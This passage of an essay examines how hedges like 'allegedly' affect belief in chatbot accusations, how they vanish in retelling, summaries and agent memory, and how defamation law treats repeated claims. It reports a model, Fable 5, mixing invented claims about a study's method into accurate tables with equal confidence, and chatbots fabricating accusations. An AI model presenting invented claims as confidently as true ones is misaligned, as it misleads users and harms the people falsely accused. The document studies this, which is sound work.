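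Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets of questions, but for many this was largely because unhedged sentences were reliably the most certain. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. This suggests that users can learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but not much from which hedge it has.

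Models may hedge less when they are not instructed to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models favour decisive, helpful-sounding answers over expressions of uncertainty. In one of the studies it covers, models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe. That study did not concern accusations, but if the same is true of them, the most serious accusations would come with the least explanation of how doubtful they are.

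### Questions about little-known people

Models have less information about obscure people, and tests on obscure people come closest to what happens when somebody asks a chatbot about a private person. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers about 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 with two public databases. The share of answers that matched neither database ranged from 40% for citizenship to 90% for who had influenced the philosopher.

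Some of the mismatched answers may be true, since databases omit many influences and borders moved during these people's lives. But the difference between the two kinds of fact makes sense, because a model can often guess a nationality from a name, while identifying someone's influences takes specific information about them. A criminal record is more like an influence. The comparison measured only errors, so it shows how often a model would need to hedge, but not whether it would.

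At least one developer has tested directly whether its model makes false accusations. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, describes prompts designed to make the model invent a lawsuit or write a partly false biography of an identifiable private person. The model refused in the vast majority of cases. Its other answers either carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person, and the results varied widely between languages and names. The developers apparently counted an answer with a disclaimer as acceptable. Unlike a refusal, however, a disclaimer protects the person only if the reader responds to it.

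False claims can also appear among true ones without any change of tone. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Fable 5, the model produced accurate tables of the results. In the same exchange, it invented three claims about how the study worked and presented them as confidently as the tables. This is a single anecdote, but ChatGPT's false answers about Brian Hood also mixed true and false claims.

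### "I'm not sure, but..."

Even a well-placed hedge helps only if it changes what users do. In an early experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Participants could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. For two of those groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

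| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reliably reduced users' agreement with the chatbot and improved users' accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could have been due to chance. Microsoft, whose employees did most of this research, now recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users.

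The evidence that hedging lowers agreement is stronger than the evidence that first-person wording matters. The first-person and impersonal groups did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than the first-person hedge did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

For a falsely accused person, the important result is how users treat wrong answers. On the four questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI. Participants were right 52% of the time when the wrong answer carried a first-person hedge and 48% when the hedge was impersonal. So even after reading that the system was unsure, they still gave its wrong answer about half the time. These figures come from an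 exploratory analysis and are less certain than those in the table.

The hedges made some people check the answers. Participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges and 23% of the unhedged ones in the same group. They said they had relied on their own reading of the AI's links for about two thirds of the answers, but they clicked on a link for only about a third. One explained that it was enough for a link's title to agree with the answer. A reader who checked only the titles could have taken Google's false overview about Wolf River Electric as confirmed, because one of the overview's links led to a press release about a real lawsuit over solar sales.

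When asked why the system had hedged, 102 of 186 participants said that it couldn't answer the question. A few thought it was protecting itself, and one wrote that it hedged "to absolve it of responsibility". People who had seen impersonal hedges blamed conflicting information or a hard question more often than people who had seen first-person hedges (52% against 41%), and blamed the limits of the system less often (7% against 21%).

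A chatbot that is unsure about a claim concerning someone's conduct has good reason to say so in the first person. "It's unclear whether Farnwick stole" suggests a real dispute about her, which is misleading if nobody has ever accused her. In that case, "I'm not sure whether Farnwick stole" is more accurate because it suggests a gap in the chatbot's knowledge.

Chatbot makers have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, though. Participants who saw them rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. A company that judges its chatbot by how often people return could conclude that it should hedge less.

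### Hedges inside long answers

Other research has found much larger effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after various opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% after a phrase that admitted "some uncertainty" before guessing, 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I am sure it's". The listed percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. That is too few for small differences between phrases to mean much, but the large differences are hard to dismiss.

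Participants in the medical experiment followed hedged answers far more than 4% of the time. One likely reason is that those answers went on to give a full explanation with sources, which may have outweighed the hedge at the start.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of length. Across several experiments, 301 people in the United States read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. With the models' usual explanations, people given multiple-choice questions thought the models more accurate than they were. They were also not much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

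The researchers then varied the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest answers contained little more than the hedge and the answer. Doubtful wording strongly lowered people's confidence. Longer explanations raised it, even though they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest answers). These models are old, but the result does not depend on how capable the model is.

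A false accusation in an AI answer often includes a date or names a court or agency. The experiment suggests that such details, true or not, can restore some of the belief that a hedge takes away.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability, by analysing only the responses in which the two already matched. People were better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers did not improve because they lacked the knowledge to do better. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

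This limitation matters less for accusations because someone who reads a doubtful claim about Farnwick can suspend judgement, while someone taking a test has to choose an answer. But a reader who must decide whether to hire her can't suspend judgement for long.

### Labels, highlighted words and standing notices

The largest experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested indicators placed outside the text of the answer. It showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with indicators such as a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. The indicators had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator.

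It makes sense that the effect disappears once people see the correct answer, because they no longer need a confidence label. People who read an accusation usually never see a correct answer, so the small initial effect is the relevant one for them.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what an AI's "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

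Hedges can encourage readers to check an answer, but readers can also rely on them instead of checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which the AI marked its uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more. Marking each relation asserted in an answer led people to click fewer links and search less, apparently because they relied on the marks. This could be worse for someone falsely accused than no marking, because a search might have exposed the error.

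Evidence on standing notices such as "AI can make mistakes" is much thinner. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, with a notice in small print, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. They then rated how much the notice had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The bold notice averaged 3.40 and the banner 3.26, and placement made no reliable difference. But participants reported an average influence of 3.12 even when there was no notice, so the question can't have measured influence well. The paragraphs on AI were about AI systems and did not resemble a chatbot's answer to a user's question.

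Some of Todkar's participants took the notice as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. If this reaction is common, a notice could make a false accusation seem more credible, but a few comments cannot show how common it is. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) describes other research on AI disclaimers as mixed. Some studies found that disclaimers made users more cautious, while another found that they often did not affect experienced users.

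Researchers have also barely tested whether chatbot users stop noticing hedges. Participants in the medical experiment saw at most four hedged answers in one session, while a regular user may see the same notice under hundreds of answers. Todkar cites research on other kinds of warnings, which people came to treat as background text after seeing them repeatedly. People would probably come to treat a notice under every chatbot answer the same way.

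### From medical questions to accusations

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe a chatbot's hedged accusation against a named person, or what they then think of that person. The closest evidence comes from experiments on hedged AI answers that accuse nobody and from the experiments on "allegedly" and "disputed", which did not use chatbots.

Hedges might work better on accusations, for two reasons. Readers may be as wary of a serious claim about a person as they were of the medical answers. Those who know the person, as many of Hood's constituents did, can also check the claim against what they already know, which most participants in these experiments could not do.

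Other differences point the opposite way. Participants knew they were judging the answers, and most saw a question with a definite solution. Someone who looks up a fiddler before booking him is thinking mainly about whether to hire him. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that controlled studies isolate the effect of one cue, while real conversations mix many. Records of real conversations won't easily fill the gap, because they show what users typed next but usually not what they believed or decided.

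The experiments also measured agreement with the system or trust in it, which are different from a reader's opinion of the accused. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. In the Berlin experiments, hedging gossip reduced trust in it by a similarly modest amount but did not detectably change how much people disliked its targets.

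A hedge that makes users more careful might do nothing to protect a person the answer accuses. The obvious precaution with a doubtful medical answer is to look further, but an organiser with doubts about a performer can simply cancel the booking.

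## How hedges disappear in memory, retelling and summaries

Many people who hear an accusation never see the AI answer it came from. Someone who read the answer may repeat the accusation from memory to a colleague or post it online, and another AI system may later summarise the post. The original hedge protects the accused at each stage only if every person and system up to that point has repeated it. The Reddit comment that passed on the false claim about Wolf River Electric dropped both of the overview's hedges.

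Hedges can become rare even if each step usually preserves them. Suppose 1,000 copies of "Odile Farnwick allegedly stole from the rowing club" each pass through four steps, and each step keeps "allegedly" 80% of the time. About 410 copies still contain the word at the end (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). After ten steps, about 107 do. For 90% of the copies to keep the word through four steps, each step would have to preserve it about 97% of the time.

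The share falls towards zero because lost hedges are never restored in this calculation. If people sometimes check the original, and each step restores the hedge to 10% of the copies that lack it, 49% of copies have it after four steps and 35% after ten. A link to the original therefore matters more the more steps a claim goes through. These rates are invented, and real steps probably differ a great deal.

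### Remembering the claim without the doubt

In four studies reported in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019) had participants read statements with likelihood words attached. Two days later, participants rated the truth of those statements, mixed with new ones. In the first study the words had opposite meanings, such as "certain" and "impossible", while in the other three they all cast doubt. In every study, participants rated the statements they had seen before as more likely to be true than the new ones, even in the three studies where every word had cast doubt.

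The researchers attribute the effect to people finding a statement easier to read the second time and taking that ease as a sign of truth. Three more studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifying words. If so, even readers who remember that the answer said "improbable" may find the accusation more plausible because they have seen it before.

Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it is well established for statements without hedges. In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh cite a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies that estimated the effect at 0.39 to 0.49 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about two thirds of new ones. But a repeated claim can seem truer than a new one and still seem doubtful, so the results of Stanley and colleagues don't show that people end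 up believing hedged accusations.

Denials may have the same problem. Brashier and Marsh describe an experiment in which people read statements such as "Crocodiles sleep with their eyes open". A week later, the opposites of those statements seemed truer to them than new statements did. By the same logic, a reader of "Farnwick did not steal from the club" might later find the theft more plausible. But psychologists disagree about this. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* cites Udry and Barber's argument that repetition makes a statement seem truer only if its meaning stays the same.

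An older experiment in Brashier and Marsh's review is closer to the case of accusations because it used crime reports. People read reports with true details in black type and false ones in red, then recommended prison terms for the robbers. Half the readers also had to search for digits as they read, and this distracted group recommended terms that reflected the false details, such as the robber having a gun. Marking every false detail in red is a clearer warning than any chatbot gives, but it failed when readers were distracted. In a related experiment, a tone interrupted people just after they learned whether a statement was true or false. They later misremembered false statements as true, but not true ones as false.

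### The sleeper effect

The sleeper effect is a stronger claim about memory. It predicts that a doubtful message becomes more persuasive over time because people lose track of the reason to doubt it before they forget the message. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues reported it in the 1940s, after showing American soldiers an army film about the Battle of Britain. On some questions, the soldiers' opinions had moved further after nine weeks than after five days, perhaps because they no longer connected what they had learned with an army film.

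The effect has replicated poorly outside particular conditions. In 1974, Gillig and Greenwald reported seven experiments that failed to produce it. Pratkanis and colleagues obtained it reliably in 1988, but only when participants noted the important arguments, learned the reason for doubt after the message, and then immediately rated the source's trustworthiness. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the available experiments in 2004 and also found that the effect was most likely when the reason for doubt came after the message and both had made a strong impression.

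A notice under a chatbot's answer also comes after the accusation. But doubt can fade only if the notice raises it to begin with, and many readers probably ignore the notice. "Allegedly" appears with the accusation, which makes a sleeper effect less likely. The "disputed" tag on tweets may be a related case. Its protection seemed to fade within ten minutes, though readers' opinion of the people pictured did not get worse over time.

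### Passing a claim along

In the 1940s, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had one person describe a picture to another, who described it to a third, and so on. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. A hedge is a small detail that could be lost in the same way, because the story still makes sense without it.

People seem to pass on impressions more accurately than details. In 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues passed information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, but people passed on their view of the chemical's danger more faithfully, because each person adapted the message to fit what they already thought. If gossip works the same way, the tenth person may hear that Farnwick is dishonest but not who accused her or of what.

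Unlike those two experiments, a study by the economists Thomas Graeber, Shakked Noy and Christopher Roth measured what happened to expressions of doubt. They played people recordings of economic forecasts and paid them to pass the content on accurately in voice messages. Other people then heard either the original or the retold version. Retelling lost more than twice as much of the information about a forecast's reliability as about its prediction. After retelling, reliable and unreliable forecasts influenced listeners about equally.

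This is strong evidence that doubt is easy to lose, because the speakers had just heard the recording and had money at stake. But it covers only one retelling, and people don't get into trouble for repeating an economic forecast too confidently. People who pass on gossip have a reason to hedge. Mahr and Csibra found that saying "somebody told me" lowers the blame if the claim turns out to be false, and courts may hold people responsible for what they repeat.

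A new hedge can hide the loss of the old one, though. Someone who reads "Farnwick possibly stole" might tell a friend "I read that Farnwick stole." The words "I read that" still hedge the accusation, but without "possibly" they suggest that the source was sure.

### Headlines and news answers

Software has begun to do much of this retelling. In late 2024, Apple's iPhones could condense several notifications from an app into one short line. On 13 December, the BBC complained about a summary, displayed under its name, with the false claim that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. New York prosecutors had charged Mangione with murder a few days earlier, but the BBC had not reported that he shot himself.

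The original contained no claim of a shooting, so the summary had no hedge to drop. A notification from November is a better example of lost qualification. It condensed a New York Times alert and falsely reported that Israel's prime minister had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In both cases, readers saw the name of a trusted newspaper or broadcaster beside words its journalists had not written.

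In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put its remaining summaries in italics. Later that year, it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that summarising may change the meaning of a headline. The suspension stopped the errors, but the warning leaves users to check each headline themselves, which makes the summaries much less useful.

Summaries of research often lose the wording that limits a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for summaries with broader conclusions than the original supported, as when "the drug helped patients in this trial" becomes "the drug helps patients", in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They analyzed 4,900 summaries by versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over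 critical details*.

In a direct comparison, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. The generalisations may have been less than five times as common, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give about 55% for the AI summaries, less than three times the human share. That would still be a large difference. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

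The models in that study are now well out of date, and scientific qualifications differ from "allegedly". News stories about suspects use "alleged" and "charged with" so regularly that a model may have learned to keep those words even while it drops "in this trial". Tests of how models answer questions about the news should be better evidence of how they handle accusations.

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran such a test with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Six percent of the answers significantly blurred the line between opinion and fact. Copilot, for example, took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview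 and presented it as fact.

The 6% doesn't directly measure how often assistants drop attributions. It is too high for that because it includes opinions credited to the wrong person, but it is also lowered by the many questions that had simple factual answers with no attribution to lose. In one of the report's examples, Gemini left out a probability rather than an attribution. The US Geological Survey's model had given a 35% probability that an earthquake in Myanmar had killed between 10,000 and 100,000 people, but Gemini mentioned only an initial estimate that the toll "could exceed 10,000".

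The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) says assistants should convey how certain a statement is. Its list of failures includes unmarked opinion and an over-confident tone, but not the omission of "alleged". Nobody appears to have published a test in 2026 that measures how often news summaries drop "alleged" or "suspected". Researchers could run one cheaply by collecting reports about people who have been charged but not tried, having several models summarise them, and counting the summaries that say the person is guilty.

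### What AI agents store

Software that saves notes for AI agents typically has a language model extract "facts" from a conversation and discard the rest. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, with five phrasings of a casual, hedged remark that a fictional employee, Alice, had become an administrator. Both products rewrote all five as flat statements. A simpler system that stored each remark word for word kept the hedge.

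Kwon then had agents use stored notes to decide who could access a computer system. One version of the test resembles an accusation, because the note understated Alice's access rights. When the note had no hedge, all three models refused every legitimate request. When it began with "rumor has it", Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B escalated the requests instead of refusing them, but GPT-4o-mini still refused them all.

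"Reportedly", which is close in meaning to "allegedly", was one of the weakest hedges. In the tests where the note overstated Alice's rights, four of five models granted as many requests after "Alice is reportedly an admin" as after the same claim without a hedge. They granted far fewer after "probably", "may" or "might". GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, also largely discounted hearsay, so better models may solve part of this problem.

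Stored notes can also persist after a correction. In some of the conversations, Alice really had been an administrator but had since lost the role. If the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their notes. If the change came up elsewhere, the old note stayed, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A note about a criminal charge could likewise remain after the charge was dropped.

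These scenarios were constructed, so they don't show how often hedges disappear in ordinary use. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) provides a rough comparison. Among 20 bad notes from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification. Among 29 bad notes from real business emails, only 2 had, and the other 27 contained wrong or invented claims. For example, one email asked two people whether the logistics department could build a report, and the note recorded that they worked together in logistics. In everyday text, errors like this may be a bigger danger than lost hedges, though one person did all the labelling and agreed with their own earlier labels only 70% of the time.

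Another model asked to check the notes, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 14 of 20 that the human labeller had judged misleading. The reason it often gave for approving a note was that the "core fact" had survived. But for an accused person, whether anyone has established the accusation matters as much as its content.

### Name matches in background checks

Employers, landlords and lenders made decisions from condensed records long before language models existed. In 2011, a California car dealership ran a credit check on a customer, Sergio Ramirez. The credit bureau TransUnion added an alert that his name matched one on a government list of suspected terrorists and others American firms may not do business with. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and Ramirez was not the person on the list.

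The alert was literally true, because it described a match between names. But as the US Supreme Court recounted in 2021, a salesman told Ramirez that the dealership would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it instead. The dealership needed to know how little the match meant, and comparing birth dates would have helped Ramirez more than any adjective in the alert.

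In 2018 the company RealPage paid $3 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint about its tenant screening reports. According to the commission, RealPage's software required an exact match on an applicant's last name but only a loose match on the first name, middle name or date of birth. It could attach a stranger's criminal record to an applicant, much as Google's overview confused Ashley MacIsaac with another man.

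Neither company's system was a chatbot. No published case appears to show an AI hiring or tenant-screening tool restating a hedged accusation as fact, though applicants rarely see the notes that would prove this had happened.

### What helps a hedge survive

Hedges sometimes last. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found in three experiments that the illusory truth effect was more than twice as large when people were not warned beforehand that some statements might be false. The difference remained after three to six days. This is some of the best evidence for general disclaimers, but participants read the warning in their instructions, before they saw the claims, and a notice under an answer may be much less effective.

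Phrasing a claim as a question also limits the effect of repetition. In experiments with 325 and 235 people, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that repeating a claim made it seem truer even when it was phrased as a question, but much less than when it was a plain statement. A chatbot still shouldn't ask "Did Farnwick steal from the club?", because the question alone can damage her reputation.

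Specific instructions seem to work better than general ones for machines. Live Science reports that chatbots asked to be accurate were twice as likely to overgeneralise as chatbots asked for a simple summary. Kwon told the model writing the notes to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of when the remark was made. Wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agents still acted on statements that had been confident from the start.

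The wording of the note also mattered. An "unverified" label beside a flat statement often had little effect, but tentative wording in the statement itself made most models more careful. In tests with 12 fictional people, Zep, a memory product designed to reconcile new information with old, never turned "probably" into a flat fact, but it turned "rumor has it" into one for 11 of the 12. To preserve doubt, a system should therefore write "Farnwick may have stolen" rather than "Farnwick reportedly stole", although "may" also draws a human reader's attention to the theft.

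News assistants have improved at separating opinion from fact, too. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems of this kind fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025. The comparison covers only a few hundred answers, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between the two tests.

The most effective remedy in Kwon's tests was to let agents also consult a reliable staff directory. The three models tested then made no wrong decisions, even though the stored note was false and confidently worded, so the remedy did not depend on a hedge. A landlord or employer who looks up the court record is making the same kind of check, provided that the record is accurate and belongs to the right person.

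## The law on repeating an accusation

Someone who repeats an accusation can be liable for it even if they keep every hedge in the original. In American and English law, writing "Odile Farnwick allegedly stole from the rowing club" can be as risky as leaving out "allegedly", unless she did steal or the writer has a legally recognised reason to report the claim.

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It lists four elements of a defamation claim, which Yale Law Tech (2021) reproduces. First, the statement must be false, defamatory and about the claimant. Second, the defendant must have communicated it to someone other than the claimant without a privilege, meaning a legally protected reason for speaking. Third, the defendant must have been at least negligent. Fourth, the statement must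 have caused a specific loss or be of a kind for which courts require no proof of one.

A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower a person in the community's estimation or "to deter third persons from associating or dealing with him". The deterrence part fits hedged accusations well because people may avoid someone they only suspect, as the homeowner choosing between solar installers might.

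In the United States, public figures must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence. English claimants generally don't have to prove fault, and a publisher who defends a statement as true must prove that it is.

### The repetition rule

Under section 578 of the Restatement, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable "as if he had originally published it". Lord Devlin stated the English version of this repetition rule in the House of Lords in *Lewis v. Daily Telegraph Ltd* (1964). To escape liability, a publisher who writes "I have been told that" before a libel has to prove that the rumour itself is true, not just that somebody said it.

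An attribution hedge can therefore be accurate and still give no defence. "Farnwick allegedly stole" is true if one club member has accused her, but a court will ask whether she stole.

Openly doubting an accusation may not protect a publisher that repeats it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* describes a 1985 case about a Rhode Island newspaper that reported an unproven rumour linking a property developer to arson. The newspaper wrote that residents who believed the rumour "stretch available facts", and that fire officials suspected local children. The court held that the report could still be defamatory.

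One reason for the rule is that the person who repeats a claim may do far more damage than the person who first made it. In *Truth (NZ) Ltd v Holloway* (1960), a newspaper had repeated a man's remark about a government minister. Lord Denning said that the harm done by the speaker alone "would be nothing compared to the damage done by this newspaper". The same reasoning applies when an AI Overview displays a rumour from a little-read web page to everyone who searches for the person's name.

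The rule also spares courts long inquiries into how reliable a rumour's sources are. Without it, a publisher could print almost any accusation after finding one person willing to make it. But people sometimes need to know about an accusation before anyone can tell whether it is true, and the defences for reporting accusations developed largely for that reason.

### Guilt, suspicion and investigation

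Wording still matters in England, because it affects what the publisher has to prove. On 23 December 1958, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail reported that the City of London Fraud Squad was inquiring into a company called Rubber Improvement, whose chairman was John Lewis. The police were inquiring, but Lewis and the company sued, arguing that readers would take the reports to mean they had committed fraud. The newspapers did not try to prove that they had. Two juries awarded Lewis and the company a total of £217,000.

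The Court of Appeal ordered new trials, and the House of Lords agreed. Courts decide what words mean by asking how a reasonable reader would understand them, and most of the judges thought that such a reader would not infer guilt from an inquiry alone. Lord Devlin explained that the reader would have to make two inferences at once, from inquiry to suspicion and from suspicion to guilt.

Lord Devlin did not think readers were always so careful. He called the idea that people treat suspicion and guilt alike "about three-quarters true" in practice, though wrong as a rule of law. The Berlin experiments, in which people disliked the targets of hedged and unhedged gossip about equally, fit that estimate. Lord Devlin still thought a writer could mention suspicion without suggesting guilt, but only by choosing words with care.

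In *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal developed his remarks into three levels of meaning. The examples in the table are invented.

| Meaning | Example | What the publisher must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | "Farnwick stole from the club." | She stole. |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | "There is good reason to suspect Farnwick." | When the words appeared, there were objective grounds for suspicion, usually in her own conduct. |
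| Grounds to investigate | "The club is looking into Farnwick's accounts." | There were grounds for an inquiry. |

According to the Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay*, the existence of an inquiry may be enough to justify the lowest meaning, but not suspicion.

The Sun lost *Chase* because of this distinction. In June 2000, the newspaper falsely suggested there were grounds to suspect a children's nurse of hastening patients' deaths. Police later concluded there were none. In its defence, The Sun cited complaints that other people had made to investigators, without asserting that the complaints were true. The court rejected this defence because a publisher cannot justify suspicion merely by showing that others were suspicious. It left open whether a publisher could rely on strong circumstantial evidence. The Sun also could not rely on the lowest meaning, that there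 was something to investigate, because its articles had clearly gone further.

A hedge can therefore help a publisher who has some real evidence. If "possibly" changes a sentence's meaning from guilt to suspicion, the publisher no longer has to prove the crime. But the hedge doesn't help when a model has confused two people. Nothing Ashley MacIsaac had done gave grounds to suspect him, so an overview calling him a "suspected" sex offender would also have failed this test.

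A particular word doesn't automatically lower the level either. In *Brown v Bower and Another* (2017), the judge described the three levels as a helpful shorthand, "not a straitjacket". An answer that begins with "reportedly" but then describes a theft in detail may still convey that the person is guilty.

### "In my opinion"

American law protects opinions that nobody could prove false, such as "Farnwick is a dreadful treasurer". Adding "in my opinion" to a factual claim does not give it the same protection.

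The leading case is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), about a newspaper column suggesting a school wrestling coach had lied at a hearing. The US Supreme Court refused to create a general exemption for opinion. It reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies knowledge of facts that show Jones lied. If those facts are false or don't exist, the statement can be defamatory.

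A speaker who states the facts behind an accusation is safer. "Farnwick had one of the two keys, and I think she took the money" lets the reader judge the inference, provided the fact is true and the speaker has left out nothing important. A chatbot could use this form when it has real evidence, but if it made up the detail about the key, it has added a false statement of fact to the accusation.

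Admitting a poor memory does not make a claim an opinion either. The American law professor Eugene Volokh gives the example of a writer who falsely recalls that a woman was convicted of embezzlement, but adds that the memory may be wrong. Volokh argues that the writer could still be liable, because the sentence is a factual claim about her.

### Defences for reporting an accusation

The fair report privilege lets journalists report accusations made in official proceedings, official reports and public meetings of government bodies. The journalist's account must be substantially accurate and fair, but the journalist doesn't have to establish whether the accusation is true. In many American states, a journalist can report a witness's testimony even while knowing that it is probably false, because the public needs to know what happens in court.

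American courts disagree about whether someone can be held liable for accurately reporting another person's accusation. In 1977, a federal appeals court recognised a neutral reportage privilege, which protects a reporter who accurately describes, without taking sides, serious charges that a "responsible, prominent organization" makes against a public figure. But most courts that have considered the privilege have rejected it. Pennsylvania's highest court did so in 2004, after a newspaper accurately reported a councilman's false accusations against two other local politicians and quoted a denial. The Volokh Conspiracy makes a good case for protecting such a report, since voters had reason to want to know that their councilman was making the accusations, even if they were false.

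England has a broader defence in section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013. The publisher must show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Courts consider what the publisher did to check the accusation and whether it asked the accused for a response. Courts must disregard a failure to verify the accusation if the publisher gave an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant. Canada has had a similar defence of responsible communication since 2009.

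An AI company may find the English defence hard to use because normally nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so nobody has formed a belief about whether publishing that accusation would serve the public. The company could argue that its belief that the system as a whole serves the public should count, but this would stretch a defence that courts have mainly applied to the decisions of editors and journalists.

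One American privilege applies only if the speaker hedges. Under section 602 of the Restatement, a person may sometimes pass on a damaging rumour privately, even without believing it, if they present it as a rumour and the relationship and interests at stake make doing so reasonable. For example, a parent may warn a daughter about a rumour that her fiancé is an embezzler. A chatbot that answers anyone who types a name has no comparable relationship with its users.

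### Three answers about one treasurer

Suppose a chatbot correctly says that prosecutors have charged Odile Farnwick with theft. The fair report privilege should protect an accurate summary of the charge, even if she is innocent. But if a jury has since acquitted her, an answer that leaves out the verdict may no longer be a fair report.

Now suppose the answer is "Members of the rowing club say that Farnwick stole," and some members do say so, but nobody has proved it. The repetition rule applies, so the company cannot defend itself merely by showing that members made the accusation. The fair report privilege does not apply because they were not speaking in an official proceeding, and club gossip about a private person falls outside the usual neutral reportage privilege. If Farnwick did not steal, an American court would still have to decide whether the company was at fault. Volokh is inclined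 to excuse a company from investigating when its program accurately reports a credible source whose claim is in dispute (*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, The Volokh Conspiracy). An anonymous rumour would be a weaker case for that exception.

Finally, suppose the chatbot answers that "several members have accused Farnwick of theft" when no member has. The attribution is a false statement of fact, as in the overview about Wolf River, so even a court that read it literally would find it false. The privileges for reporting accusations don't help, because they require an accurate account of what somebody said.

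An invented accuser can harm someone's reputation without convincing anybody that the person committed the crime. Lord Devlin gave a similar example in *Lewis*, where he wrote that "logic is not the test". A report that a court acquitted a man of a crime he was never charged with might lower his reputation, even though it literally clears him.

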